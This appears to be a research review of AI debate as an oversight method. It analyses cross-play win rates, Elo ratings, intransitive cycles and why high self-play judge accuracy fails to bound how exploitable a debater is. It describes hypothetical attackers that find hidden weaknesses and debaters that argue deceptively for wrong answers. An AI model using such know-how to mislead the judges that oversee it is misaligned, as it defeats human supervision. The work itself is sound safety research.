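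Some attacks need more turns than a short debate allows. For example, an attacker may need to get its opponent to commit to a claim, ask about a detail, and then point out that the answer contradicts the claim. This attack is impossible in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tournament, which had only opening arguments, and could barely begin in Arnesen and colleagues' two-turn debates. A one-turn debate is a different game from a six-turn debate and has its own exploitability, so a good record in the short game is not evidence of safety in the long one.

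Extra turns help only if the debaters use them to refute each other and those refutations affect the judge's decisions. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals affected their judge's decisions, and the judge was just as accurate after one turn as after two. They could not tell whether the models failed to refute each other or the judge ignored good refutations. If the models failed to refute each other, even a debater that won most of its matches had rarely faced a serious objection.

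### An exploit that leaves no trace in the table

In a hypothetical tournament, four debaters, A, B, C and D, share a base model and debate questions about short stories, using quotations to support their answers. A beats B in 60% of debates, C in 65% and D in 70%. None of the four ever checks which character is speaking in a quotation, because their training didn't reward it.

Suppose two versions of A behave identically unless an opponent asks that question. One answers it sensibly, and no opponent can beat it more than 55% of the time. The other names the wrong character, then contradicts its own case while trying to defend the mistake. An opponent that asks the question in every debate beats this version 95% of the time.

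| | A answers sensibly | A contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss rate against B, C and D | 35% | 35% |
| Worst loss rate in the pool | 40% | 40% |
| Loss rate to the best response | 55% | 95% |
| Exploitability | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The tournament produces the same win rates for both versions because no debate in it includes the question on which they differ. Ten thousand more debates from the same pool would make the estimate of the 40% loss rate against B more precise, but the rate would still be 40% for both. The versions also share any figure calculated from the table, such as an Elo rating.

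A's weakness stays hidden because B, C and D have not learned to raise the question that would reveal it. They may have the same weakness, but D would still expose A by raising that question, even if D could not answer it either.

Real debaters sample their words at random, so one might occasionally ask who is speaking. If an opponent did so in one debate out of a hundred, A's overall loss rate against it would rise by about half a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a match of a few hundred debates. Someone reading the transcripts might discover the collapse, but only if they noticed that these few losses had something in common.

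### Larger and more varied pools

One could object that the example depends on a small pool of similar debaters, and that a larger or more varied pool would include one who asks the question. Adding debaters does help in one respect, because it can raise a debater's worst loss rate against the pool but never lower it, so the lower bound on exploitability can only get tighter.

The average loss rate, by contrast, may hardly change when an opponent that exploits A joins the pool. Suppose the pool grows to 50 opponents, of whom 49 beat A 35% of the time and one asks the damaging question and wins 95% of the time. A's average loss rate is then 36.2%, barely higher than before. Adding very weak opponents would lower the average even though A had not changed.

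Whether a larger pool helps depends on what its new members do differently. Reedi and colleagues' prompts produce very different styles, and a prompt that calls for deception may well bring out tactics that an ordinary debater would not try. In one of their runs, deceptive prompts overtook rational ones in the last two generations. But every prompt draws on the same model's knowledge, and the prompts that survive are those that beat typical opponents. The researchers also measured how different the strategies were by comparing numerical representations of their text, but two strategies can differ widely on such a measure and still both fail to expose the same weakness.

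Models from different developers, such as those in Carro and colleagues' tournament, give better coverage because they differ in training as well as style. They may still have learned from much of the same text. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) attributes part of the strong agreement between leading language-model judges to their model families and training data, and debaters could resemble one another for the same reason.

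Changing the judge also does not test debaters against opponents missing from the tournament. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, six of the seven judges ranked the four debaters in the same order, and the seventh, the weakest, could not tell them apart. This is good evidence that the ranking was not peculiar to one judge, but it provides none about arguments that the four debaters never made.

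A pool whose members adapt to their opponents answers the objection better. In Chen and colleagues' tournament, questioners stayed on the same subject 20.2% of the time after exposing a failure, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. When a questioner later returned with new questions to a subject its opponent had failed on, the opponent failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% on subjects with no earlier failure. When a different questioner asked, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%. Some of this difference may reflect general ability, because weak models fail more often on every subject and so account for more of the earlier failures. Even so, the results suggest that opponents that remember earlier rounds can find lasting weaknesses without any training.

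The same tournament shows that a model that is good at answering questions may be poor at writing questions that expose failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview had the second-highest answer accuracy, at 97.6%, but only 5.3% of its own questions exposed a failure, compared with 23.1% of GPT-5.5's. If the same is true in debate, a pool of the best debaters could be bad at finding each other's weaknesses.

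The adaptation was also limited. Each questioner had ten rounds against an opponent, after which its record of the exchange was wiped, and its weights never changed. The subjects were as broad as natural science or logic, so returning to a subject is much less precise than finding the one question that makes an opponent contradict itself. The questioner would become a targeted attacker if it had thousands of rounds against a frozen opponent and were rewarded for each success.

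To argue that win rates against a pool of opponents show how exploitable a debater is, researchers would need evidence that at least one member of the pool exploits each of the debater's serious weaknesses. A larger and more varied pool makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it. Researchers can test a pool, as they can test an attacker, by planting weaknesses in a debater and checking whether the pool finds them. But a pool that finds the planted weaknesses may still miss kinds that its designers did not think of.

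### Training progress and heavy losses

Cross-play is well suited to measuring whether training has made a model better at winning, which self-play cannot measure. The rise in win rate from 31% to 67% is clear evidence that Arnesen and colleagues' training worked as intended. They also used cross-play to choose between ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. The debater rewarded directly with the judge's confidence won 58% and 59% of its debates against debaters trained with two alternative formulas.

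Their improvement also carried over to a judge not used in training. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the debates, the checkpoints' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the training judge. For models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51.

However, beating earlier checkpoints does not imply lower exploitability. A player who switches from always choosing rock to always choosing paper beats its earlier self every time but is just as exploitable as before. The 82.5% win rate shows that the trained model usually beat its starting point, but doesn't measure how many new weaknesses the training introduced.

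A heavy loss sets a lower bound on a model's exploitability even when nobody built the opponent as an attacker, so the match does give a bound for the starting model. The best estimate of that bound is 0.325 under Arnesen and colleagues' scoring rule. If the match covered all 433 of their test questions, the margin of sampling error is between three and four percentage points, so the starting model's exploitability was at least about 0.29.

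These lower bounds are usually highest for the weakest debaters. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-3.5-Turbo without best-of-N lost 86.5% of its debates to a version of Claude 2.1, so its exploitability is at least about 0.37. The bound for the top seed is 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The top seed may be much less exploitable, or it may not have faced an opponent that could exploit it.

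## Elo ratings

An Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, turns a debater's win rates into one number. Debate researchers use these ratings to compare all debaters on one scale and predict results for pairs that never met. This works only if one number can describe how a debater performs against everyone, which isn't the case when an opponent is specialised to beat that debater.

### From win rates to ratings

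If debaters $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

Equal Elo ratings predict a 50% win rate, a 100-point lead predicts 64%, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. Only the difference matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues set the plain version of Claude 2.1 to zero. Across their language-model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 then had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60. This 201-point gap predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 76% of debates between the two. They never met in the tournament, so this figure is an extrapolation from their matches against other debaters.

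After each chess game, a player's rating changes by $K(S - \hat{p})$ points, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the player's predicted probability of winning, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. With $K = 32$, a player rated 100 points above their opponent gains about 12 points for winning and loses about 20 for losing.

Debate researchers usually have a finished table of win rates, so they can fit all the ratings at once. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimise

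$$\sum_{(i,j)} (\hat{p}_{ij} - p_{ij})^2,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the observed win rate, averaged over both assignments of sides, and the sum covers the matches actually played. They repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples to get confidence intervals, and also fitted separate ratings for debaters defending correct and incorrect answers.

Another common method chooses the ratings that make the observed results most likely. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that under these ratings, each debater's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When every pair debates equally often, the ratings therefore rank debaters in the same order as their average win rates.

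Khan and colleagues checked their ratings against TrueSkill, a system that also estimates each rating's uncertainty. The two sets of ratings had correlations of 0.989 or higher and gave identical rankings. This suggests the fitting procedure is sound, but it doesn't test whether one number is enough to describe a debater's skill, because TrueSkill also represents skill by a single average.

### A top-rated debater that loses 95% of the time

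Elo ratings lose information by compressing the results within a pool into one number per debater, and they don't measure how debaters perform against opponents outside the pool.

Debater S beats each of eight ordinary debaters 80% of the time, and the ordinary debaters tie with one another. Debater X beats each ordinary debater only 30% of the time, but beats S 95% of the time. In a round-robin, the average win rates are

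$$S: \frac{8(0.80) + 0.05}{9} = 71.7\%, \qquad X: \frac{8(0.30) + 0.95}{9} = 37.2\%,$$

and 48.9% for each ordinary debater. S ranks first and X ranks last.

To fit the ratings, set the ordinary debaters at zero. Let $a$ and $b$ be the predicted probabilities that S and X beat an ordinary debater, and let $p$ be the predicted probability that S beats X. Matching predicted wins to actual wins gives

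$$8a + p = 6.45, \qquad 8b + (1 - p) = 3.35.$$

The Elo formula supplies a third condition, because the odds that S beats X must equal S's odds against an ordinary debater divided by X's:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

The solution is $a = 0.708$, $b = 0.392$ and $p = 0.789$. S has a rating of about +153 and X about −76.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by Elo |
|---|---|---|
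| S against an ordinary debater | 80% | 71% |
| An ordinary debater against X | 70% | 61% |
| S against X | 5% | 79% |

The ratings predict that S will usually beat X, the one opponent that almost always beats S. The fit is poor here because this pairing is only one of the nine that determine S's rating. Khan and colleagues' least-squares method does slightly worse, predicting that S beats X 83% of the time.

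Suppose the predicted win rates were the true ones in a second pool. Every debater would have the same total number of wins as before, so the fitted ratings would be identical, and someone who saw only the ratings couldn't tell which pool produced them. In the first pool, S's exploitability is at least 0.45, because a best response does at least as well as X. In the second, nobody beats S more than 29% of the time, and S's exploitability could be zero.

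In the first pool, debaters with higher ratings lose more often to their worst opponents. S loses 95% of its debates against its worst opponent, an ordinary debater loses 80%, and X loses 70%. The corresponding lower bounds on exploitability are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. X may still be the most exploitable, since these are only lower bounds, but the tournament gives the strongest evidence of exploitability for S, which has the highest rating.

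If nobody had built X, the ratings would predict every win rate in the pool exactly, including the 80% that S achieves with a rating of +241. S would still lose 95% of its debates against an opponent like X. An accurate fit within the pool is therefore no evidence that S lacks such an opponent.

### The condition for one number to be enough

Rearranging the Elo formula gives

$$r_i - r_j = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}.$$

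The right-hand side is the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$, expressed in Elo points. For any three debaters, the rating differences cancel:

$$(r_i - r_j) + (r_j - r_k) + (r_k - r_i) = 0.$$

If ratings reproduce all the win rates, the log-odds around every such loop must also add up to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove the converse, that if the sum is zero for every trio, some set of ratings reproduces every win rate exactly. When some sums are not zero, they split the table of log-odds into rating differences and a cyclic part that Elo ratings cannot reproduce. In the cyclic part, each debater's advantages over some opponents cancel its disadvantages against others.

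Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1, and multiplying them gives 3.5 to 1, or a 77.8% win rate. Elo ratings can fit all three pairings exactly only if A beats C at that rate.

The win rates among S, X and an ordinary debater fail the test badly. S's odds of beating the ordinary debater are 4 to 1, and the ordinary debater's odds of beating X are 7 to 3, so under Elo S should beat X about 90% of the time. In Elo points, S's advantage over the ordinary debater is 241, the ordinary debater's advantage over X is 147, and X's advantage over S is 512. These add up to 900 instead of zero.

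Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar cycle among real Go programs. They fitted Elo ratings to seven variants of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. A variant that relied on a policy network, which proposes moves, beat Zen every time. Zen beat a variant that relied on a value network, which evaluates positions, 60% of the time. The value-network variant beat the policy-network variant 70% of the time. The Elo predictions were wrong about the favourite in two of these three pairings. They gave the policy-network variant a 59% chance of beating the value-network variant, and the value-network variant a 58% chance of beating Zen.

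Elo can also rank debaters wrongly when there is no cycle of winners. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes games where the first player beats the second and third, and the second beats the third. These games are transitive, but Elo also requires the log-odds of the first player beating the third to equal the sum of the log-odds of the first beating the second and the second beating the third, which may not hold.

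Suppose the first of three players wins 55% of its games against each of the others, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. The first player averages 55% and the second averages 70%, so Elo ranks the second higher and predicts that the first beats it only 39% of the time. In a debate tournament, a debater that nearly always beats weak opponents could likewise outrank one that wins more than half its debates against every opponent, despite having a known losing match-up against it.

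### Who plays whom

When the log-odds aren't additive, ratings also depend on the schedule. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that any fixed schedule linking all the players has one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. But if the table has a cyclic part, at least two schedules give the same players different ratings, even though their win probabilities are unchanged.

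The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of matches connects each pair of players. The rating difference between two players is then the sum of the log-odds along that chain. If different chains between the same players have different sums, the ratings depend on which matches the organisers chose.

The pool with S and X shows how large the effect can be. The rows below have the same debaters and true win rates, and differ only in the number of debates between S and X. The ordinary debaters have a rating of zero in every row.

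| How often S debates X | S's rating | X's rating | Predicted chance that S beats X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | +241 | −147 | 90% |
| As often as any other pair | +153 | −76 | 79% |
| Eight times as often as any other pair | −12 | +83 | 37% |

S falls from first place to last, swapping places with X. A Swiss tournament would probably produce results close to the top row, since it would rarely match the leader with the weakest debater. More debates under the same schedule would not correct the error, because it doesn't come from chance.

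Copies of a debater have a similar effect. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding many copies of an opponent raises the rating of an agent that beats it and lowers the rating of one that loses to it. Adding seven copies of X to the round-robin would put S about 105 points below the ordinary debaters, although the copies reveal no new weakness in S. If a debate pool consists largely of versions of one base model, any weakness or strength they share is also counted many times.

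The problem has come up in board games. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) report that in preliminary experiments, the Elo ratings of unchanged agents varied significantly depending on which other agents took part. They therefore relied mainly on win rates against a fixed baseline and included Elo ratings only as supplementary information.

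To calculate those supplementary ratings, they gave the baseline 1000 points and converted each agent's win rate against it, so an 89% win rate becomes a rating of about 1363. This rating doesn't depend on which other agents take part, but it only expresses a win rate against one opponent in different units. Ratings from different debate papers are comparable only if the papers use the same pool of agents, schedule, judge and questions.

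### Ratings with more than one number

Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, which adds a short list of numbers to each debater's rating. In the simplest version, debater $i$ has a rating $r_i$ and two further numbers, $c_i$ and $d_i$. In natural-log units, the predicted log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$r_i - r_j + c_i d_j - d_i c_j.$$

The last two terms depend on how the two debaters' numbers combine, so a debater can have an advantage over one opponent and a disadvantage against another with the same rating. This allows the terms to represent a cycle. On the eight Go programs, this version predicted the correct favourite in all three pairings of the cycle. It estimated a 98% chance that the first variant would beat Zen and a 72% chance that the second variant would beat the first.

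Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and give each debater only two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, which they call a disc rating. The predicted log-odds are $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$. If every $v$ equals 1, this reduces to ordinary Elo. In their tests on real game data, including chess and StarCraft II, disc ratings predicted new results better than Elo.

Disc ratings can reproduce the whole table for S and X. One solution is:

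- ordinary debaters: $u = 0$, $v = 1$
- S: $u = 1.386$, $v = -1.318$
- X: $u = -0.847$, $v = -1.318$

For S against X, the formula gives $(1.386)(-1.318) - (-1.318)(-0.847) = -2.94$, which corresponds to a 5% win rate. The same numbers also reproduce the win rates against an ordinary debater, 80% for S and 30% for X.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) proves that the transitive part of either of these two systems can put players in the wrong order even when the game has no cycles, because both systems try to match the size of each advantage as well as its direction. The paper's first remedy is to shrink large advantages before fitting Elo ratings, so that a 95% win rate counts for little more than a 55% one. With enough shrinkage, the ratings order players correctly in any transitive game without ties. In the three-player example, the player who beats both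 others would come first. However, shrinkage can't put S and X in the correct order, because their pool has no correct order.

A simpler check is to compare each observed win rate with the one Elo predicts. The difference, called a residual, is −74 percentage points for S against X. Researchers should report the largest residual as well as the average, because the average size across all 45 pairings is only about 5 points.

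All three methods reveal X's threat to S when X is in the pool and the two have debated. If they never met, the remaining results fit ordinary Elo exactly and every residual is zero. Disc ratings don't help either, because the results against ordinary debaters determine $u$ for both S and X but leave both values of $v$ free, so S's predicted chance of beating X could be anything. If X is not in the pool, none of the methods can detect the threat. When every pair has played, the plain table of win rates already contains the 5%, so the main benefit of a more elaborate rating is better predictions for missing matches.

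### Cycles among language-model debaters

The little evidence available suggests that debaters in ordinary pools rarely form cycles, which would make intransitivity less of a problem. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, a tournament among 11 models produced almost perfectly transitive results, with stronger models typically winning 70–90% of their debates against weaker ones. The paper concludes that if a new model beats model A and loses to model B, its ability very probably lies between theirs.

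That tournament included models of very different strengths, which makes cycles less likely, because a weak model could beat a strong one only with a tactic that overcame a large difference in general ability. Vadori and Savani cite earlier research on real games that found many cycles at intermediate skill levels, fewer among weak players and fewer still among the strongest. Checkpoints from one training run, or models of the same generation, may therefore form cycles more often than a pool of weak and strong models.

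In Khan and colleagues' published win rates with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, a single ranking of the debaters is consistent with the winner of all 40 matches. The log-odds are also nearly additive. In each of the nine trios whose members all played one another, multiplying the odds from the two closer pairings predicts the strongest debater's win rate against the weakest to within four percentage points.

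This supports Elo among neighbouring debaters, but it covers only nine of the 1,140 possible trios, and seven of those nine consist of versions of a single model. Some of the margins are too small to establish an order. For example, every winning margin among the three highest-ranked versions of GPT-4-Turbo is less than a percentage point.

A table of win rates predicted by the Elo formula can never show a cycle. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) presents such a table for a competitive-debate system and several ordinary models. It also estimates that a new system's ranking becomes fairly stable after about 15 debates. That may be enough to place a debater roughly within a pool, but a debater with a stable ranking can still have a severe weakness against one opponent, as S shows.

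Carro and colleagues report both observed win rates and the win rates that Elo predicts, so readers can compare them pair by pair. In their debates with alternating speeches, for example, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 76% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 200 points. However, their pool has only four models, which gives only four trios in which a three-way cycle could occur.

Cycles can also come from the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models that compare single answers rather than debates. It found non-transitive preferences in all four scenarios, which ranged from models with similar win rates to models with very different ones. A debate judge with the same tendency could produce a cycle even if no debater had a particular weakness against another. Repeating the debates with a different judge would help show whether the judge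 or the debaters caused the cycle. Styles of argument might form cycles too. For their model in *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) assume that, among appeals to logic, emotion and authority, no style beats both of the others.

None of these tournaments included a targeted attacker. Such an attacker is the most likely source of a cycle like the one involving S and X, because it may beat only its target. To learn how common these cycles are, researchers would have to train attackers against several debaters, enter them in a complete round-robin, and publish the win rate for every pair.

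## Persuasiveness scores and judge accuracy with stronger debaters

Researchers fit Elo ratings to the judge's verdicts, so a high rating doesn't show whether the debater was arguing for the truth. To test whether persuasive debaters help the judge, they compare ratings with judge accuracy. In several experiments accuracy rose with the ratings, which suggests that training debaters to win will favour correct answers. But researchers normally measure accuracy in debates between copies of one model, which are little evidence of how that model would fare against an opponent built to beat it.

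### Two ratings for one debater

Khan and colleagues count one debater as more persuasive than another if the judge picks it in more than half of their debates, averaged over both assignments of sides. This measure requires no answer key, so researchers can use it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

With an answer key, they can also treat each debater as two players, one defending correct answers and the other defending wrong ones. Let $r_i^C$ and $r_i^I$ be debater $i$'s correct-side and incorrect-side ratings. When $i$ defends the correct answer against $j$, the predicted probability that the judge sides with $i$ is

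$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j^I - r_i^C)/400}}.$$

Judge accuracy is the share of self-play debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. If the formula also holds when a debater debates a copy of itself, accuracy depends only on the gap $r_i^C - r_i^I$. A gap of 200 points would give an accuracy of 76%.

A debater can therefore become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. Suppose training adds 100 points to both its rating when arguing for correct answers and its rating when arguing for wrong ones. The new version beats the old one about 60% of the time, but the gap between its two ratings is still 200 points, so the judge's accuracy is still 76%. Accuracy rises only if training improves the arguments for correct answers more than the arguments for wrong ones.

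### From a rising trend to a claim about truth

Debaters that score as more persuasive on these measures have so far led to more accurate verdicts. Extrapolating from this trend suggests that optimising debaters further should make verdicts more accurate still. Arnesen and colleagues explicitly treat a positive trend as evidence that debate will keep favouring truth with more advanced AI systems. If this is right, developers could get honesty by rewarding wins, which they can observe, even though they often can't observe honesty itself.

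A trend in self-play accuracy doesn't show that a debater near the top of the trend is hard to beat when it defends the truth. Showing that would require evidence about the best possible case for the wrong answer.

Researchers often support the inference by contrasting debate with consultancy, where accuracy tends to stay flat or fall as the consultant becomes more persuasive. Part of this contrast is arithmetic. Let $a_C$ and $a_I$ be the judge's approval rates for consultants defending correct and wrong answers. Accuracy in consultancy is

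$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_C + 1 - a_I\right),$$

so a consultant that always persuades the judge brings accuracy down to exactly 50%. Self-play debate has no such limit, because one copy wins and the other loses however persuasive they both are. The contrast is still informative, since Khan and colleagues found that optimisation helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers. They suggest that their models already argued well for the truth, and that optimisation gave them a chance to explore deceptive approaches.

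### The evidence from 2023 and 2024

The first of these studies, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), found no strong relationship between debaters' Elo ratings and accuracy for any given judge. It used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 on questions about passages hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was the judge's margin in favour of its answer. Later checkpoints had higher Elo ratings, and best-of-N sampling raised them further. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited abilities were a likelier explanation for the lack of a strong relationship than a fault in debate itself.

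Accuracy did rise when the judge was also trained on the correct answers, from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 steps. Each figure averages over debaters of many strengths, so the gain comes from the judge's training rather than from more persuasive debaters. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%.

Khan and colleagues reported much more encouraging results. With GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 on both sides, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%. Without any arguments, model judges scored 48% and human judges 60%, and with consultancy they scored 54% and 78%. The researchers then had each debater from their tournament debate a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and found that judge accuracy correlated strongly with Elo rating. The advantage of arguing the correct side, measured by the gap in ratings, also grew as these debaters became more persuasive.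 Arnesen and colleagues later pointed out that the relationship is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4.

Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts of every debate in which a human judge chose wrongly, about 12% of the total. In 67% of these, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often it never quoted a passage in the story that clearly proved its case or disproved its opponent's. In 26%, it failed to respond adequately to the other side's arguments. These debaters were among the most persuasive in the study, but such weaknesses still lost them debates against copies of themselves.

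Kenton and colleagues tested the trend on a wider range of tasks in 2024. Higher-rated debaters led to higher accuracy when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' study. On text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, such as mathematics and logic, the debaters differed less in both rating and accuracy. The researchers suggest that a judge relies more on the debaters when it can't see the evidence. All five debaters argued better for correct answers than for wrong ones, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with their ratings.

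Kenton and colleagues' results for best-of-4 are harder to reconcile with the inference. Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's Elo rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. They call the lack of improvement in accuracy a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because best-of-N is supposed to stand in for training.

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to find that training debaters improves judge accuracy. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with their fully trained model than with the model they started from, a difference of about 17 questions out of 433 that is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-6}$). The trained debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants trained in the same way persuaded the judge more often but did not change its accuracy. In the final consultant's second speech, 98%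 of the quoted material repeated its first.

The extra evidence probably explains more of debate's success here than rebuttal does. Averaged over training checkpoints, the judge was 68% accurate with a single consultant, 75% with double consultancy (which allows no rebuttal), and 77% with debate. A debater can improve on this measure by finding better quotations, and may learn very little about defending them.

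### Debaters' beliefs and useful critics

Correct-side and incorrect-side ratings don't distinguish debaters that lie from debaters that believe a wrong answer. A sincere but mistaken debater might defend the wrong answer as well as an honest opponent defends the right one. In their 2025 study of moral dilemmas and disputed opinions, Carro and colleagues first recorded which side each model favoured. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for that side.

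If models are persuasive mainly when they argue for what they believe, the correct side should have the largest advantage on questions the models already answer correctly. That advantage could disappear on questions they get wrong, where accurate supervision is most valuable. The study's questions had no agreed answers, so it couldn't measure judge accuracy or test this prediction.

The study found that two reasonable measures of persuasive skill can give conflicting results. When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model favoured, it rated those that went against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. But the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sided more often with models arguing for their own view. The judge's own opinions may explain part of this. It gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and assignments of sides, and on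 average chose the same answer in 84.5% of them.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic improves a weak judge's verdicts on code and logic problems. They scored the judge on macro-F1, which averages how well it recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Among the correct verdicts reviewed for one of the other two pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% when it had no critic and in 16–31% when it had one.

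For the three successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. A judge that follows the critic this closely is accurate only when the critic is accurate. Here the critic was free to agree with the proposer and was not rewarded for winning. If training rewarded the critic for changing the judge's mind, the same reliance on the critic could make the judge less accurate.

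### Why high self-play accuracy does not bound exploitability

A hypothetical debater, P, answers questions about short stories. It finds good quotations, but if its opponent says that a quotation is out of context, P apologises and withdraws it, even when the quotation was fair. In self-play, P's copies never make this accusation, and the judge picks the correct answer 80% of the time.

Now let P defend the correct answer in every debate and change only the opponent that defends the wrong one.

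| Opponent defending the wrong answer | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| A copy of P | 80% |
| A stronger general debater | 74% |
| An attacker trained only to beat P | 35% |

The stronger debater chooses better quotations and writes more clearly, so P loses somewhat more often. The attacker may be worse at both, but it challenges every quotation P offers. P withdraws them one by one, until the judge has some evidence for the attacker's answer and none for P's.

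Let $A(p, d)$ be judge accuracy when $p$ defends the correct answer and $d$ defends the wrong one. Since $p$'s copy is one of the possible opponents,

$$A(p, p) \geq \min_d A(p, d).$$

Self-play accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the judge's accuracy when P faces its worst opponent. Showing that P is hard to exploit would require a lower bound. For example, 80% accuracy in self-play is consistent with either 35% or 5% against the worst opponent.

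The example also gives a lower bound on P's exploitability as defined earlier, which averages over both sides. Suppose the attacker can identify the correct answer. When it defends that answer, it can imitate P and win 80% of the time. It wins 65% of the time when it defends the wrong answer, so it averages 72.5%, and P's exploitability is at least 0.225. If the stronger general debater wins 84% of the time from the correct side and 26% from the wrong one, it averages 55%, which gives a bound of only 0.05.

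Elo ratings wouldn't reveal the danger either. The Elo formula predicts 74% instead of 80% only if the stronger debater's incorrect-side rating is about 59 points above P's, and it predicts 35% only if the attacker's is about 348 points above P's. But an attacker that beats only P would have a low rating, as X did in the earlier tournament.

Some experimental evidence supports the smaller of the two drops. Radhakrishnan found that differences in Elo rating between the honest and dishonest debaters seriously affected judge accuracy, though less so when the judge had been trained. Self-play removes these differences by design, so it is a fair way to test whether truth has an advantage between equally strong debaters, but it excludes the mismatches that an attacker would exploit.

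A rising trend in self-play accuracy also doesn't imply that debaters are becoming more robust. For example, P could be the last of three checkpoints whose self-play accuracies were 74%, 77% and 80%, while accuracy against attackers trained separately for each checkpoint fell from 55% to 45% to 35%. This might happen if training taught the model to rest its whole case on quotations. Quotations help the judge in self-play, but the more P relies on them, the more it loses when an opponent gets it to withdraw them.

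Self-play can also inflate judge accuracy when debaters concede. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. Suppose the copy assigned the wrong answer concedes in 20% of debates, and the judge is right in all of those and in 75% of the rest. Overall accuracy is 80%, but it would fall to 75% with an opponent that argues no better and never concedes. The researchers therefore advised others to choose prompts by Elo rating instead of accuracy, since a debater that always concedes when assigned the wrong answer would give 100% accuracy and be useless for supervision.

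A judge's bias can also cancel out when two copies of one model debate each other. In a small tournament, Khan and colleagues asked debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words and found that longer arguments earned higher ratings from GPT-4-Turbo. Two copies write at similar length, so neither gains much from this bias and accuracy may hardly change. An attacker that wrote more than its target would gain from it. The researchers imposed strict word limits to control this bias, but such limits can only be designed for biases that someone has already noticed.

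### One kind of optimisation at a time

Even for predicting judge accuracy, the trend covers only the debaters that researchers happened to build, and how they built them affects the result. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the best-of-N drafts and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base selected the drafts instead, accuracy under the same judge was lower and less closely related to the debaters' ratings. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers reused the original ratings instead of running a new tournament. Still, this result, Kenton and colleagues' best-of-4 result and the absence of a trend in Radhakrishnan's experiment together suggest that the same increase in persuasiveness doesn't always change accuracy by the same amount.

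The models' starting point also matters. If honesty training had made these models worse at defending wrong answers, optimisation that removed this handicap could raise their incorrect-side rating faster than their correct-side rating. Judge accuracy would then fall as persuasiveness rose. Training an attacker to defend wrong answers against one debater is an extreme case of such optimisation, and the published trends include no debater trained this way.

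Judge accuracy rose or stayed about level with stronger debaters, which counts against the fear that optimising for judge approval would mainly teach debaters tricks that help the wrong side. If it had, accuracy would have fallen, much as it did with Khan and colleagues' consultants. This is evidence about moderate optimisation against an equal opponent, which win rates alone could not have provided.

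### How much depends on the judge

A persuasiveness score depends on the judge as well as the debater. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same tournament matches. In one pairing, a version of Claude 2.1 beat the weakest GPT-3.5-Turbo debater 86.5% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 78.7% with Claude 2.1 and 70.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Taken alone, these win rates correspond to Elo gaps of 323, 227 and 151 points. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings for all three models, but the weaker judges distinguished less between good and bad debaters.

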